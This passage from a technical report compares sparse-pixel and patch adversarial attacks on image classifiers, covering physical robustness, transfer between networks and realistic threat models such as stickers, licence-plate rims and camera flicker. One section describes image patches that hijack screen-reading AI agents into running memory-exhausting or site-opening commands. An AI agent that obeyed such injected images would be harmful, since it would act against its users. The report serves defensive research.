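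The same shift hardly affects a 20 by 20 cm patch. It still fully covers 19 by 19 pixels, or 361 of the original 400, and partly covers another 80 around the edge.

Distance has a similar effect. From twice as far away, the sign spans 30 pixels, each pixel covers 2 by 2 cm, and the small sticker can fill at most a quarter of a pixel.

| On the sign | Lined up with the pixels | Shifted by half a pixel both ways | Twice as far away, at best |
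|---|---|---|---|
| Square dot, 1 cm wide | full change in 1 pixel | a quarter of the change in 4 pixels | a quarter of the change in 1 pixel |
| Straight line, 1 cm wide | full change along one row | half the change along two rows | half the change along one row |
| Patch of one colour, 20 by 20 cm | full change in 400 pixels | full change in 361 pixels | full change in 100 pixels |

The patch does this well only because it is a single colour. Fine detail inside a patch blurs as badly as isolated dots do. After a half-pixel shift, each pixel inside the patch becomes the average of four neighbouring patch colours, so a checkerboard of single black and white pixels turns grey.

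For the linear classifier from earlier in the report with independent weights, a half-pixel shift cuts the damage done by the best 25 free pixels from about 65 points to 16, and by the best 5 by 5 patch from about 29 to 7. The shift spreads each change equally over its intended pixel and three others, whose weights are as likely to raise the score as to lower it. If the weights are constant within 5 by 5 blocks, the best attack changes a whole block in one direction and keeps about 49 of its 60 points after the shift.

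A perturbation therefore needs a coarse pattern to survive a shift, which a patch can hold but isolated pixels can't. However, an attacker who optimises a patch for one exact position has no reason to make its pattern coarse. This may be why Karmon and colleagues' image-specific patches stopped working when moved by a single pixel.

### Shrinking and compressing a photograph

Resizing hinders even an attacker who can edit the photograph itself. If software reduces a photograph from 3,000 pixels high to 224, each pixel the model receives covers a block about 13 pixels wide, or about 180 original pixels. If the software averages each block, turning one original pixel from black to white changes the resized pixel by only about 1.4 of the 255 colour steps.

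To recolour 50 input pixels completely, the attacker has to paint 50 separate blocks of the photograph, about 9,000 original pixels in all. A scattered-pixel attack on the classifier's input is thus a group-sparse attack on the photograph. (Some software shrinks a picture by keeping one pixel from each block and discarding the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps could get by with changing 50, but a different crop or size would probably ruin the attack.)

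Compression also removes some attacks. Giulivi and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures with three one-pixel-wide scratches, then saved them as JPEG files. At a quality setting of 85, this restored the correct label on 41.4% of the pictures but lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 74.4%. Even at a setting of 99, where JPEG changes a picture very little, it restored 25.7%. They didn't test square patches this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether patches survive compression better.

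### Designing a patch for printing

Brown and colleagues made their patch tolerate different views by training it on many of them. In symbols, they chose the patch p that maximises

E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A rotates and rescales the patch by a random transformation t and pastes it into a random image x at a random location l. P is the probability that the network gives to the target label ŷ, and E is the average over all the random choices. A detail that helps at only one alignment adds almost nothing to this average, so training favours patterns that work across many.

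Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a second method deals with that. Sharif and colleagues introduced a non-printability score for their glasses, and later sticker attacks adopted it:

NPS = Σ over colours c in the patch of Π over printable colours q of |c − q|

A colour's score is the product of its distances from each colour the printer can produce, so it is zero for a printable colour and large for one far from all of them. For a printer with only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while black and white score 0. Adding this score to the quantity the attack minimises pushes the patch towards printable colours.

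A third term, called total variation, often penalises fine texture. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so smooth areas add little to the total and sharp edges add a lot. It penalises scattered pixels heavily because each isolated pixel has four edges. 400 of them have 1,600 edges, while a 20 by 20 patch of one colour has only the 80 around its outline. Applying this penalty to freely placed pixels would therefore push them to clump together.

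Brown and colleagues used only the averaging. They trained their patch on five ImageNet networks at once and printed it with an ordinary colour printer. To show that it works physically, they present the banana-and-toaster scene described earlier and a video, but they report no success rate over many photographs. They advise anyone who prints the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, which suggests that it tolerates only modest rotation.

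### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, measured success more systematically. They wanted to make a classifier read a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", using black and white stickers that look like graffiti. Their method, RP2, is the one that later competed with DorPatch against PatchCleanser. It minimises

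λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)]

The mask M confines the change δ to the stickers, and λ sets the penalty on the size of δ. The last term is the average loss J for the target label y* over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ moves and rotates the stickers to match the sign in each picture. Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles in different light, and the others had synthetic changes in cropping, brightness and viewpoint. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they thought synthetic changes alone might miss subtle physical effects.

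They found that the position of the stickers mattered, and they used a sparse attack to choose it. They first let the attack change any part of the sign's surface, with a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) that concentrates the changes in a few places. They then drew sticker shapes over those places and optimised again inside the shapes. A search that favours few changed pixels can therefore help an attacker decide where to put larger pieces.

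The researchers photographed each sign in the laboratory from a set of distances and angles, then filmed it in the field from a car driving towards an intersection. On one of the two classifiers they had built, the stickers produced the target label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames. On the other, the figures were 80% and 87.5%. They also covered a real stop sign with a full-size poster of one, which succeeded in every stationary and drive-by test on one classifier. In a separate test, a single sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave "phone".

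These numbers come from conditions that favoured the attackers, who had full access to the classifiers. The classifiers were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary test images and received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car must first find the sign, usually with a detector, a model that locates and labels objects in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the signs did not fool the detectors of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, drew the same conclusion and noted that autonomous vehicles use detectors more often than classifiers.

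That title was right to include "currently", because Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper and that they had since extended their method to attack one called YOLO. The negative result is good evidence that those particular stickers didn't work on detectors, but weak evidence that no sticker could.

### Dots on a camera lens

One physical attack does scatter its changes. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly transparent sticker with up to ten small printed dots over the lens of a camera. The dots are far too close to the lens to be in focus, so each appears in the picture as a soft, translucent blob. At each pixel, the result is

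(1 − α) × original colour + α × dot colour, with α = α_max exp(−d^β)

where d is the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by the square of its radius. The dot is strongest at its centre, where its opacity is α_max, and β controls how sharply it fades.

Li and colleagues measured how printed dots appear through a camera before designing their attack, whereas most attacks design a perturbation first and then try to print it. They photographed the same scenes with and without a dot in front of the camera and adjusted their formula for the dot until it reproduced the photographs. They repeated this for 50 dots, which also let them measure how each printed colour came out in the picture. They then fixed the radius, opacity and fading at the measured values, so the attack could vary only each dot's position and its colour, from a set of ten. The search tried every allowed position and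 colour for one dot at a time, keeping the others fixed, and then fine-tuned the positions with gradients.

The attack had to make a network give a chosen wrong label to every view of one kind of object, such as calling any keyboard a computer mouse. In tests on real video with five pairs of labels, it succeeded about half the time on average (the paper gives both 49.6% and 52%) and cut the classifier's average accuracy to 27%. In a digital simulation on ImageNet pictures of street signs, it cut accuracy from 64% to 18% and produced the chosen label 33% of the time on average over 50 random targets.

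This shows that an attack can survive a camera with its changes in up to ten separate places, but not that isolated pixels can. In one of the paper's illustrations, each dot has a radius of 40 pixels and an opacity of at most 30%. On a 224 by 224 image, each dot would cover about 10% of the picture, so a few would far exceed any L0 budget in this report. The dots also avoid both problems that ruin small stickers on a sign. They are blurred from the start, so resizing destroys little fine detail. And because the sticker moves with the camera, each dot stays in the same place in the picture however far away the object is.

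Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in LED screens as another physical example of sparse perturbations. A screen's pixels stay in fixed positions relative to each other, but the camera still has to resolve them, which gets harder with distance.

### What makes an attack deployable?

Giulivi and colleagues call an attack deployable if it changes only pixels that belong to the target object and keeps those changes within one small connected region. The first condition rules out frames and faint changes across the whole image, since an attacker can't repaint the background of a street scene. The second rules out scattered pixels, because the attacker would have to position many separate pieces correctly relative to one another.

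These are sensible rules of thumb, but the physical tests don't follow them closely.

| Attack | Only on the target object | One connected region | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | no, it lay beside the banana | yes | worked in the demonstrated scene |
| Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers | yes | no, several stickers | 84.8% and 87.5% of drive-by frames |
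| Eykholt and colleagues' microwave sticker | yes | yes | labelled "phone" |
| Li and colleagues' dots | no, on the lens | no | about half of video frames |
| Giulivi and colleagues' single scratch | yes, if clipped to the object | yes | not tested |

Three of the four successful attacks violate at least one condition, so neither is necessary. Giulivi and colleagues' strongest attack also violates the second condition, because it uses three separate scratches. They acknowledge that extra scratches make an attack harder to apply and treat five as a reasonable maximum.

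An attack that meets both conditions can still fail. A scratch one pixel wide can lose half its contrast when the view shifts by half a pixel, and it fades further with distance. Giulivi and colleagues tested their scratches on single digital views of traffic signs and left changes in pose, lighting and background to future work. One practical advantage of scratches is that an attacker could in principle draw them with a marker or a spray can, while a patch needs a printer.

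The size of each piece is a harder limit than relative position, which may be easier to get right than the second condition implies. Li and colleagues printed all their dots on one transparent sheet, which fixes the spacing, and an attacker could do the same for a sign. The poster attack also solves the positioning problem, because a poster can carry changes anywhere on the sign.

Suppose the attack has to work when the 60 cm sign spans only 30 pixels, and the attacker wants every piece to fill at least one pixel completely, wherever the pixel grid falls. Each piece must then be two pixels wide, or 4 cm. One 20 by 20 cm patch has the same area as 25 such pieces. At the closer distance, where the sign spans 60 pixels, each piece is a 4 by 4 pixel block.

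Nemcovsky and colleagues tested this kind of attack digitally, and on standard networks their small blocks did only somewhat worse than free pixels. An attacker using small stickers might therefore get much of the advantage of scattering without isolated pixels. Eykholt and colleagues' results with separate stickers are consistent with this, but they never compared them with one large sticker of the same area.

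None of these physical tests compares a patch with scattered changes on the same object under equal conditions. The tests also differ in classifier, target and camera, so their success rates can't be used to rank the shapes. A fair experiment would use 400 square centimetres of the same sign for each attack, divided into one square, 25 squares 4 cm wide or 400 squares 1 cm wide. All three would be optimised over the same range of views and filmed from the same car. The arithmetic above suggests that the 1 cm squares would do badly at a distance, but it is an open question which of the other two would do better.

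### Using the attack on another network

A printed attack can also fail because the camera feeds a different network from the one the attacker studied. An attack made on one network, the source, transfers if it also fools another. The evidence that scattered-pixel attacks transfer varies widely with the method.

Zhong and Liu attacked two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, by changing 20 pixels. The table shows success rates in per cent.

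| Attack | VGG to VGG | VGG to ResNet | ResNet to ResNet | ResNet to VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (Sparse-RS) | 53.9 | 28.4 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| Sparse-PGD, strict colour updates | 58.0 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 48.0 |
| Sparse-PGD, updates to all colours | 64.9 | 40.0 | 52.7 | 56.7 |

The attacks transferred 28% to 57% of the time, which sounds high for 20 pixels, and the gradient attacks transferred better than random search in both directions. The results on the source network are puzzling, because the same attacks left an undefended ResNet-18 with 0.0% accuracy in the paper's main tests but succeeded at most 52.7% of the time here. Two of the three attacks made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-11 more often than they fooled ResNet-18. This could happen if "ResNet to ResNet" means two separately trained copies, or if the attacks ran for much less time. Either way, the table can't show how much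 success an attack loses when the network changes.

He, Wang and colleagues (2021) give clearer evidence from ImageNet in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*. They made untargeted attacks on Inception v3 and tested them on three other networks. One of the attacks, GreedyFool, adds the most useful pixels step by step. The figures are percentages.

| Attack made on Inception v3 | Pixels changed | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
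|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool, fewest pixels | 0.11 | 100 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| GreedyFool, with a safety margin | 0.67 | 100 | 15.1 | 26.4 | 11.9 |
| PGD₀ | 0.56 | 56.5 | 22.0 | 23.6 | 9.7 |
| Trained generator | 0.46 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 85.9 | 46.2 |

Standard GreedyFool fools its source network every time by changing about 100 pixels of a 299 by 299 image, but it almost never fools other networks. It stops as soon as the source network mislabels the image, which leaves the image just past that network's boundary between two labels. The boundary is in a slightly different place in another network, so that network may still label the image correctly. When GreedyFool continued until the wrong label led by a set margin, it changed six times as many pixels and its success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 2.2% to 15.1%.

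The best method in the table is a generator, a separate neural network that takes an image and outputs a mask and a set of colours in one pass, without any search. He and colleagues trained it on the whole ImageNet training set. When they trained the same generator on only the image under attack, it fooled the source network more often (87.1% compared with 61.2%) but ResNet-50 less often (44.0% compared with 63.8%). Training on many images seems to help with a change of network in much the same way that training on many views helps with a change of camera position, because the attack can no longer depend on quirks of a single case.

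Image size may also matter. When He and colleagues trained the generator on ResNet-50, which takes 224 by 224 images, it fooled Inception v3 only 25.9% of the time, slightly less often than GreedyFool with a margin did. They suspect the cause is the difference in image size between the two networks.

Forcing a chosen label on another network is much harder. When the target was "vulture", no attack produced that label on another network more than 0.4% of the time. For "bubble", the generator succeeded 10.4% of the time on ResNet-50. GreedyFool produced "bubble" 99.9% of the time on its source network, but less than 0.2% of the time on each of the other three.

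### Universal patches on another network

Croce and colleagues also tested whether their universal 50 by 50 pixel patches, which cover about 5% of the image, transfer between networks. The patches made with gradients worked almost every time on their source network, but only 3.3% of the time when moved from ResNet-50 to VGG and 0.0% of the time from VGG to ResNet-50. Universal frames six pixels wide succeeded 0.0% of the time in both directions.

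Random search that queried VGG directly worked far better, with a success rate of up to 72.9%. But making a single patch takes 100,000 steps, each run on 30 images, for a total of three million runs of the network.

These figures don't show that scattered pixels transfer better than patches. Zhong and Liu's 28% to 57% is for attacks made for one image and aimed at any wrong label, on a dataset with ten labels. Croce and colleagues' patches had to work on any image and produce one label out of 1,000. When He and colleagues' scattered pixels also had to produce a chosen label, they nearly always failed too, although the attack could adapt to each image. The attacker's goal and the training method explain so much of the variation that they hide any effect of shape. Measuring that effect would require comparing image-specific patches with scattered pixels, using the same number of pixels, source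 network and goal.

Attacks that change more of the image do appear to survive better. In experiments by He and colleagues, which capped each change at 10 colour steps, transfer rose steadily with the number of changed pixels. Success on ResNet-50 went from 32.8% with 8% of the pixels changed to 86.8% with 39%. Brown and colleagues found something similar when they combined printing, a camera and an unfamiliar model by pointing Demitasse, a phone app for recognising images, at their printed patch. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

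## Which constraint better describes real attackers?

Most real attackers are limited more by which part of a scene or image they can change than by how many pixels they can change. A vandal can reach a road sign but not the sky behind it, and an online seller can change a product photograph but not the page around it. A patch constraint resembles these limits more closely than a cap on scattered pixels does, although the regions attackers can change are often larger and more irregular than the squares researchers test.

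In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that security research should start from what a particular attacker can do. They asked whether the attacker has to start from a given image, and what they must preserve in it. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to keep the match watchable, while someone unlocking a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Well over fifty papers had instead assumed that the attacker starts from a randomly drawn image and makes a change that is small by some mathematical measure, such as the L0 count. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where attackers would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

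### Stickers and licence plates

Someone placing a sticker can alter any surface they can reach. Physical access, the risk of getting caught and sometimes the law limit how much they can cover, but none of these limits is a fixed number of pixels. A sticker also covers fewer pixels when the camera is farther away, so a pixel budget that fits it at one distance is wrong at another. A limit defined as a region on the surface of the object, such as a road sign, holds at any distance.

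For licence plates, the law can determine the mask. Some drivers in the United States want to avoid the police cameras that read the plates of passing cars. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, set out to fool an open-source plate reader without breaking Texas law. They concluded that a sticker on the plate might be illegal but that a border outside it was allowed, so they printed an 8.4 by 16.8 inch poster and mounted it behind the plate, leaving only a rim visible. Around a standard 6 by 12 inch plate, the rim has about the same area as the plate.

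They computed the pattern from 240 photographs, spent less than $100 and had AI coding assistants write all the code. Under the best conditions, the rim cut the plate reader's accuracy by 60% and made it output a plate number they had chosen 18% of the time. However, they had access to the reader's weights and designed the rim for one specific car.

This has the shape of a frame attack, but the frame surrounds an object instead of the whole image. The same rim would probably be illegal in Florida, where the Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) bans putting material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with detecting or recording any of the plate's details. A law-abiding driver therefore has a smaller mask in Florida than in Texas. *scarecrow*, a publicly available program, makes a similar frame from a photograph of the user's plate, and its description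 warns that the law varies by location.

The closest thing to a scattered-pixel attack on the road is a license plate decal by Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer. According to Carscoops, a car news site, the decal adds small dots meant to confuse plate readers while keeping the number readable to people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Jordan computed patterns to use against readers such as YOLOv8 and OpenALPR.

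A driver like this has a reason to change only a little, because too many dots would make the number hard to read. But the dots all lie on or near one plate and, like small stickers on a sign, must be large enough for the camera to resolve. On a 30 cm plate that spans 100 pixels, they must be about 6 mm wide.

Other attackers can cover a whole surface with a pattern. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used commercial digital licence plates to display adversarial patterns. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a demonstration that used the car itself as the surface, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) compared the result to turning the car into a blindfold. Neither attack is small by any measure in this report.

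Gilmer and colleagues doubted that such attackers would bother with computed patterns. A driver could use a clear spray that spoils photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud, which would also defeat a person checking the pictures. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it over. Either works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

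Opponents of plate readers have mostly used simple physical methods. In *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, Anderson (2026) counted at least 36 states where people had vandalized Flock Safety cameras. They have stolen the cameras, sawed them down, shot at them and covered them in paint and stickers. One man in Minnesota legally blocks a camera with a sign taped to a roof rake. But these people want to stop the cameras from recording everyone, so their methods don't show what a driver would do to hide one car.

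### Uploaded files

The main objection to limiting the number of changed pixels is that someone who uploads a picture controls the whole file. Software that can edit 50 chosen pixels can edit all the others just as easily, so a 50-pixel limit doesn't describe what any real attacker can do.

People who already evade automatic filters are constrained by the content they want to deliver. In examples given by Gilmer and colleagues, pirates crop a film, put it inside a larger background or re-film it from a television screen. Spammers put their advertisement in an image made from scratch, so there is no original image from which to count changes.

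The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel in it, and hardly anyone would see the difference, while 50 bright dots on a clear sky stand out. An uploader who wants to escape notice would therefore do better with faint changes everywhere than with a few changed pixels.

The frame attack of Żołna and colleagues suits an uploader better, since a border leaves the film intact. But the uploader could also alter the film itself, so keeping to the border is a sensible choice rather than a limit.

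Limiting the number of changes makes more sense when each change has a drawback for the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues exempt an earlier study of spam detection from their criticism because it gave a realistic justification for its L0 limit. In a text message, for example, each misspelled word may help the message get past a filter but also makes it harder to read, so the spammer would want to alter few words. An attacker who edits an image file rarely faces a similar drawback for each changed pixel.

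### Screens that AI agents read

An AI agent that operates a computer often works from screenshots. It sends each one to a model that handles images and text, then carries out the clicks, keystrokes or commands in the model's reply. Anyone who can get an image onto the screen can try to influence that reply.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, called such pictures malicious image patches. Their attacker controls the picture in a social media post or part of a desktop background, either of which takes up about a seventh of the screenshot. They also capped how far each colour could change, so that the picture would look harmless to a person. The attack is therefore limited to one region, like a patch attack, and to small colour changes, like a faint-change attack.

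The model has to write out one of two exact programs, 33 or 52 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). One overloads the computer's memory and the other opens a pornographic website. A patch made for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, but never on a different screenshot.

The researchers then optimised each patch over 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once. On requests and screenshots not used in the optimisation, these patches worked every time when the model always output its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens with some randomness. The patches also worked, less reliably, when the agent used different software to find the buttons and text on the screen. But even a patch optimised for three versions of the Llama 3.2 model failed on a fourth.

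Work from 2026 is more specific about who controls the region. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker is a merchant or advertiser who can alter only the images they upload to a trusted site. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) considers product thumbnails and profile photos. Its attacker knows roughly what the site looks like, but not where on the page the site will place the image. In most patch attacks on classifiers, the attacker chooses the position.

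*AgentHijack* (2026) keeps the patch at a fixed place on the page but uses a stricter test of success, which an attack passes only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a service stopped or a configuration file changed. In all three of these 2026 papers, the attacker can optimise the image on the agent's own model, so the results are weak evidence about agents whose models are secret, especially since Aichberger and colleagues' patch didn't transfer.

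Limiting changes to a single region describes these attackers well, because a seller can repaint their own photograph but can't recolour the browser's address bar. A limit of 50 scattered pixels would let them recolour the address bar and stop them from repainting the photograph.

The patch constraint describes other attackers on the web less well. *SnapGuard* (2026) distinguishes a seller who controls one image from a website owner who controls the whole page and so has no patch limit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) puts fake pop-ups in advertising banners, whose size and position depend on the ad space the site sells.

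Attackers may not need to compute pixels either. Aichberger and colleagues cite research in which plain-language instructions written by people misled agents running the best models of the time. They argue that filters catch text more easily than faint changes to an image, which would be a reason to prefer computing pixels. But until filters stop plain text, an attacker who can place an image could try writing instructions in it.

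### Camera interference and dead pixels

Some attackers change the picture while the camera is taking it. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor one row at a time. If a light flickers during the reading, some rows record it on and others off, which leaves stripes across the picture.

Suppose a camera with a very short exposure reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, and a light flashes 1,000 times a second, staying on for half of each cycle. Each flash brightens about 25 rows, so the picture has 20 bright stripes. When the picture is scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, each stripe is five or six pixels high. People see a steady light because the flicker is too fast for the eye.

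In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this effect to attack traffic sign recognition. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes the weakness as inherent in sensors that work this way.

A group-sparse limit with rows as the groups comes closest to describing this attacker. However, the usual tests allow changes to only one or a few rows, whereas the stripes in the example cover half the picture. They also allow each pixel in a row to change colour independently, whereas a flickering light mostly brightens the whole lit part of a row together. A one-row test may therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on which mismatch matters more.

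*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on self-driving car cameras, mentions random readout as a defence. If the sensor reads its rows in random order, the flicker should hit many separate rows instead of forming stripes. Shrinking the picture would then average bright and dark rows and remove most of the contrast. The number of changed rows stays the same, so this defence works only by changing the shape of the attack.

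The survey also covers sound that disturbs movable lenses, electromagnetic interference, and an attack that injects altered image data between the camera and the computer. An intruder on that connection could presumably replace the whole picture, much as someone uploading a file could.

Dead pixels are the best physical match for the scattered-pixel limit, because they are few, separate and completely wrong. Croce and Hein gave failing pixels as one reason to study it. But no attacker chooses where pixels fail. In the linear example with independent weights, an attacker who picks the best 25 pixels lowers the score by about 65. If 25 random pixels instead each move one unit up or down at random, the score typically shifts by about 5, in either direction. A classifier could therefore fail against the worst 25 pixels and still classify images correctly under nearly all real faults.

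Resizing usually makes faults milder still, because it averages a dead sensor pixel with its neighbours. A dead pixel on a display doesn't affect a screen-reading agent, because the screenshot comes from the computer's memory, not the panel. Faults are a good reason to test random failures, but they only weakly justify testing the worst possible placement.

### In defence of the pixel count

A constraint can be worth studying even if no attacker follows it. Scattered-pixel attacks include every other shape with the same number of pixels, so if a network resists all of them, the defender doesn't have to guess which shape an attacker will use. DorPatch showed how badly a defense can fail when the defender guesses wrong.

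This argument is strong in principle but covers only small shapes. Aichberger and colleagues' attacker controlled a seventh of the image, which would be 7,168 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The free-pixel certificates described earlier covered a median of 16 pixels on ImageNet. Current defences therefore can't use the worst case over all shapes to guarantee robustness for a region that large.

The pixel count is also simple, so separate research groups can measure the same thing. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to introduce mathematical limits of this kind as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other threats. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow even on toy problems and that newer problems involving language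 models are less clearly defined, which is a reason to keep some simple problems.

However, the scattered-pixel limit hasn't fulfilled either part of the hope very well. Training against free pixels only partly protects against patches, and tests with patches showed that some published accuracies against free pixels were too high.

### Is a square any more realistic?

Patch research usually assumes one square of fixed size, placed where the attacker chooses, and few of the attackers above fit that description. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's rim has a hole in the middle. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers in their field tests. A seller gets a rectangle whose position the website decides, and could buy a second one, which may be enough to void the guarantee of a defence whose certificate depends on the declared number of patches.

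An attacker may not need a carefully designed shape. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and showed them to a network trained to resist faint changes. It took a median of six tries to cause an error. A line is connected, so it is closer to a patch than to scattered pixels, but a test that uses only square patches would miss it.

A more accurate threat model would start from a mask covering everything the attacker can change, except what they must preserve to get what they want. For the driver in Texas, the mask would cover the area around the plate but not the plate itself. The patch constraint is a rough version of this because it puts most of the image off limits. The pixel-count constraint lets the attacker choose any k pixels in the image. Attackers who can't edit the image file rarely have that freedom, and those who can edit it seldom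 have a reason to stop at k.

### What attackers have done so far

There is little evidence of real attacks that use either kind of computed perturbation. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples.

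A security company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues data on about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

They recommend judging attacks by cost, including people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winners used 320 queries but were the last team to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Pixel counts, like query counts, leave out the time an attack takes. Fifty small stickers take much longer to put up than one large sticker of the same total area, and an attacker on a public street would care more about the time than the area.

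This evidence is limited because the search is several years old, phishing pages aren't photographs, and a successful attack may go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their title's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best, much as Sparse-RS does. AI assistants have made the work easier since 2022, as the $100 rim shows.

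Reports of "real-world" attacks also need care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases taken mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It discounted some of them, for example because academics carried them out without malice or because the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goal. The recent patterns for cars and plates are mostly demonstrations of this kind.

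The clearest case of motivated people changing an object to confuse computer vision comes from the war in Ukraine. From autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as a way to make planes hard for vision models to identify. Moore's remarks support this explanation of the tyres, but they don't show that the tyres caused any missile to miss.

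Several coarse groups of pixels would be the closest fit for the tyres, because they are many separate objects and each is far larger than a single pixel. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone computed where to put the tyres. Moore also warned that if the other side retrained its models to recognise planes with tyres, Russia could put something else on top the next day.

| Attacker | What they can write to | Limit that fits best | Evidence of use |
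|---|---|---|---|
| Someone putting stickers on a sign | any part of the sign within reach | one or more regions on the object | researchers' field tests |
| Driver avoiding plate readers | the area around the plate, where the law allows it | frame around an object | researchers' tests and a public program |
| Air force protecting parked bombers | the tops of the aircraft | several large groups | in use since 2023, effect unknown |
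| Someone uploading a file | the whole file | no pixel limit, but the content must survive | cropped and re-filmed video, image spam |
| Seller or advertiser on a page an agent reads | their own image | one region, placed by the website | laboratory tests |
| Owner of a page an agent reads | the whole page | no pixel limit | a threat model in research |
| Someone flickering a light at a camera | the brightness of many rows | groups of rows, with little control inside each | research demonstrations |
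| Faulty sensor, with no attacker | a few scattered pixels | random scattered pixels | ordinary faults, not attacks |
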